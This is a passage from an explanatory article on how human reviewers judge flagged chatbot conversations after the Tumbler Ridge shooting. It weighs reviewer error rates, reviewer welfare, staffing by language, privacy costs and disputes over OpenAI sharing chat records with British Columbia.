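Adding reviewers doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the disagreement over the Tumbler Ridge account suggests. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which is consistent with each misjudging about 15% of cases. If reviewers deciding whether a user is dangerous made independent errors at the same rate, the results would depend heavily on how the company combined their opinions.

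| Rule for reporting a user | Dangerous users reported | Harmless users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two reviewers is in favour | 98% | 28% |
| Both reviewers are in favour | 72% | 2% |
| At least two of three are in favour | 94% | 6% |

If five of 100 escalated users were dangerous, the first rule would on average report all five, along with about 26 harmless users. The second would report about four dangerous users and two harmless ones. A third reviewer helps if the errors are careless. It helps much less if the reviewers disagree about how much evidence justifies calling the police, because the company has to settle that policy question in advance.

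Review can also harm the reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American moderators who said that reviewing disturbing material had damaged their mental health. Chatbot conversations may be difficult in a different way, since a reviewer reads about one person's despair at length and usually doesn't learn what happened to them.

Stricter thresholds make reviewers' work more distressing. Of the 96 conversations a reviewer reads each day, about six would involve someone with real signs of psychosis or mania at the loosest setting in the staffing table, and about 71 at the strictest. The strictest setting needs the fewest reviewers but gives each of them the most distressing work. Shorter shifts and time for recovery would protect them but would require more staff.

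Each language needs a minimum number of reviewers, however few users it has. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. A language with 100,000 weekly users would produce only enough flags for about two reviewers at the loosest setting, so the company would have to hire twice as many as the workload required or leave some flags waiting overnight. Machine translation would save money but could lose the slang or irony that makes a human reader useful.

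Reviewers also need to know about the user's country. O'Leary promised Canada local helplines and direct contacts with its police. A company with users almost everywhere would need similar knowledge of each country, including whether a police visit is likely to help someone in a mental-health crisis or put them in danger.

### The cost to privacy

At the loosest setting in the staffing table, strangers would read the conversations of about 12 million people a week who had no signs of psychosis or mania. Some would have discussed an affair, an abortion or an illness they had told nobody else about. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information, keeps the work on secure systems and binds reviewers to confidentiality. These measures reduce the risk of leaks, but someone has still read the conversation, which may be what a user minds most.

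Readable records can also reach the authorities in other ways. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for the content of conversations in the second half of 2025, and the company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. These requests are very few relative to the number of users, but they nearly doubled from one half-year to the next. Like alerts to families, the possibility that police will read a conversation could make people less willing to confide.

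In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, a March 2026 column on the shooting, the law professor Geist (2026) argued for more openness from AI companies rather than wider reporting of users to the police. Openness has been hard to obtain. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities, and that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the province. The province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. In October the company asked a court to review that order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

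Outsiders can't judge how well a company's reviewers do their job if they see neither the conversations nor the reasons for a decision, though the company may have legitimate reasons to resist a particular demand for a user's conversations. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, describes reported talks between Solomon and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would provide an independent check, but more strangers would read private messages.

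Auditing only a random sample of dismissed cases would limit the intrusion on users' privacy. If 1% of dismissals were wrong, independent experts who reread 1,000 of these cases with the names removed would find about ten mistakes. That would be enough to reveal a serious problem with the rules, but the experts would have to work quickly to help any of the ten people.
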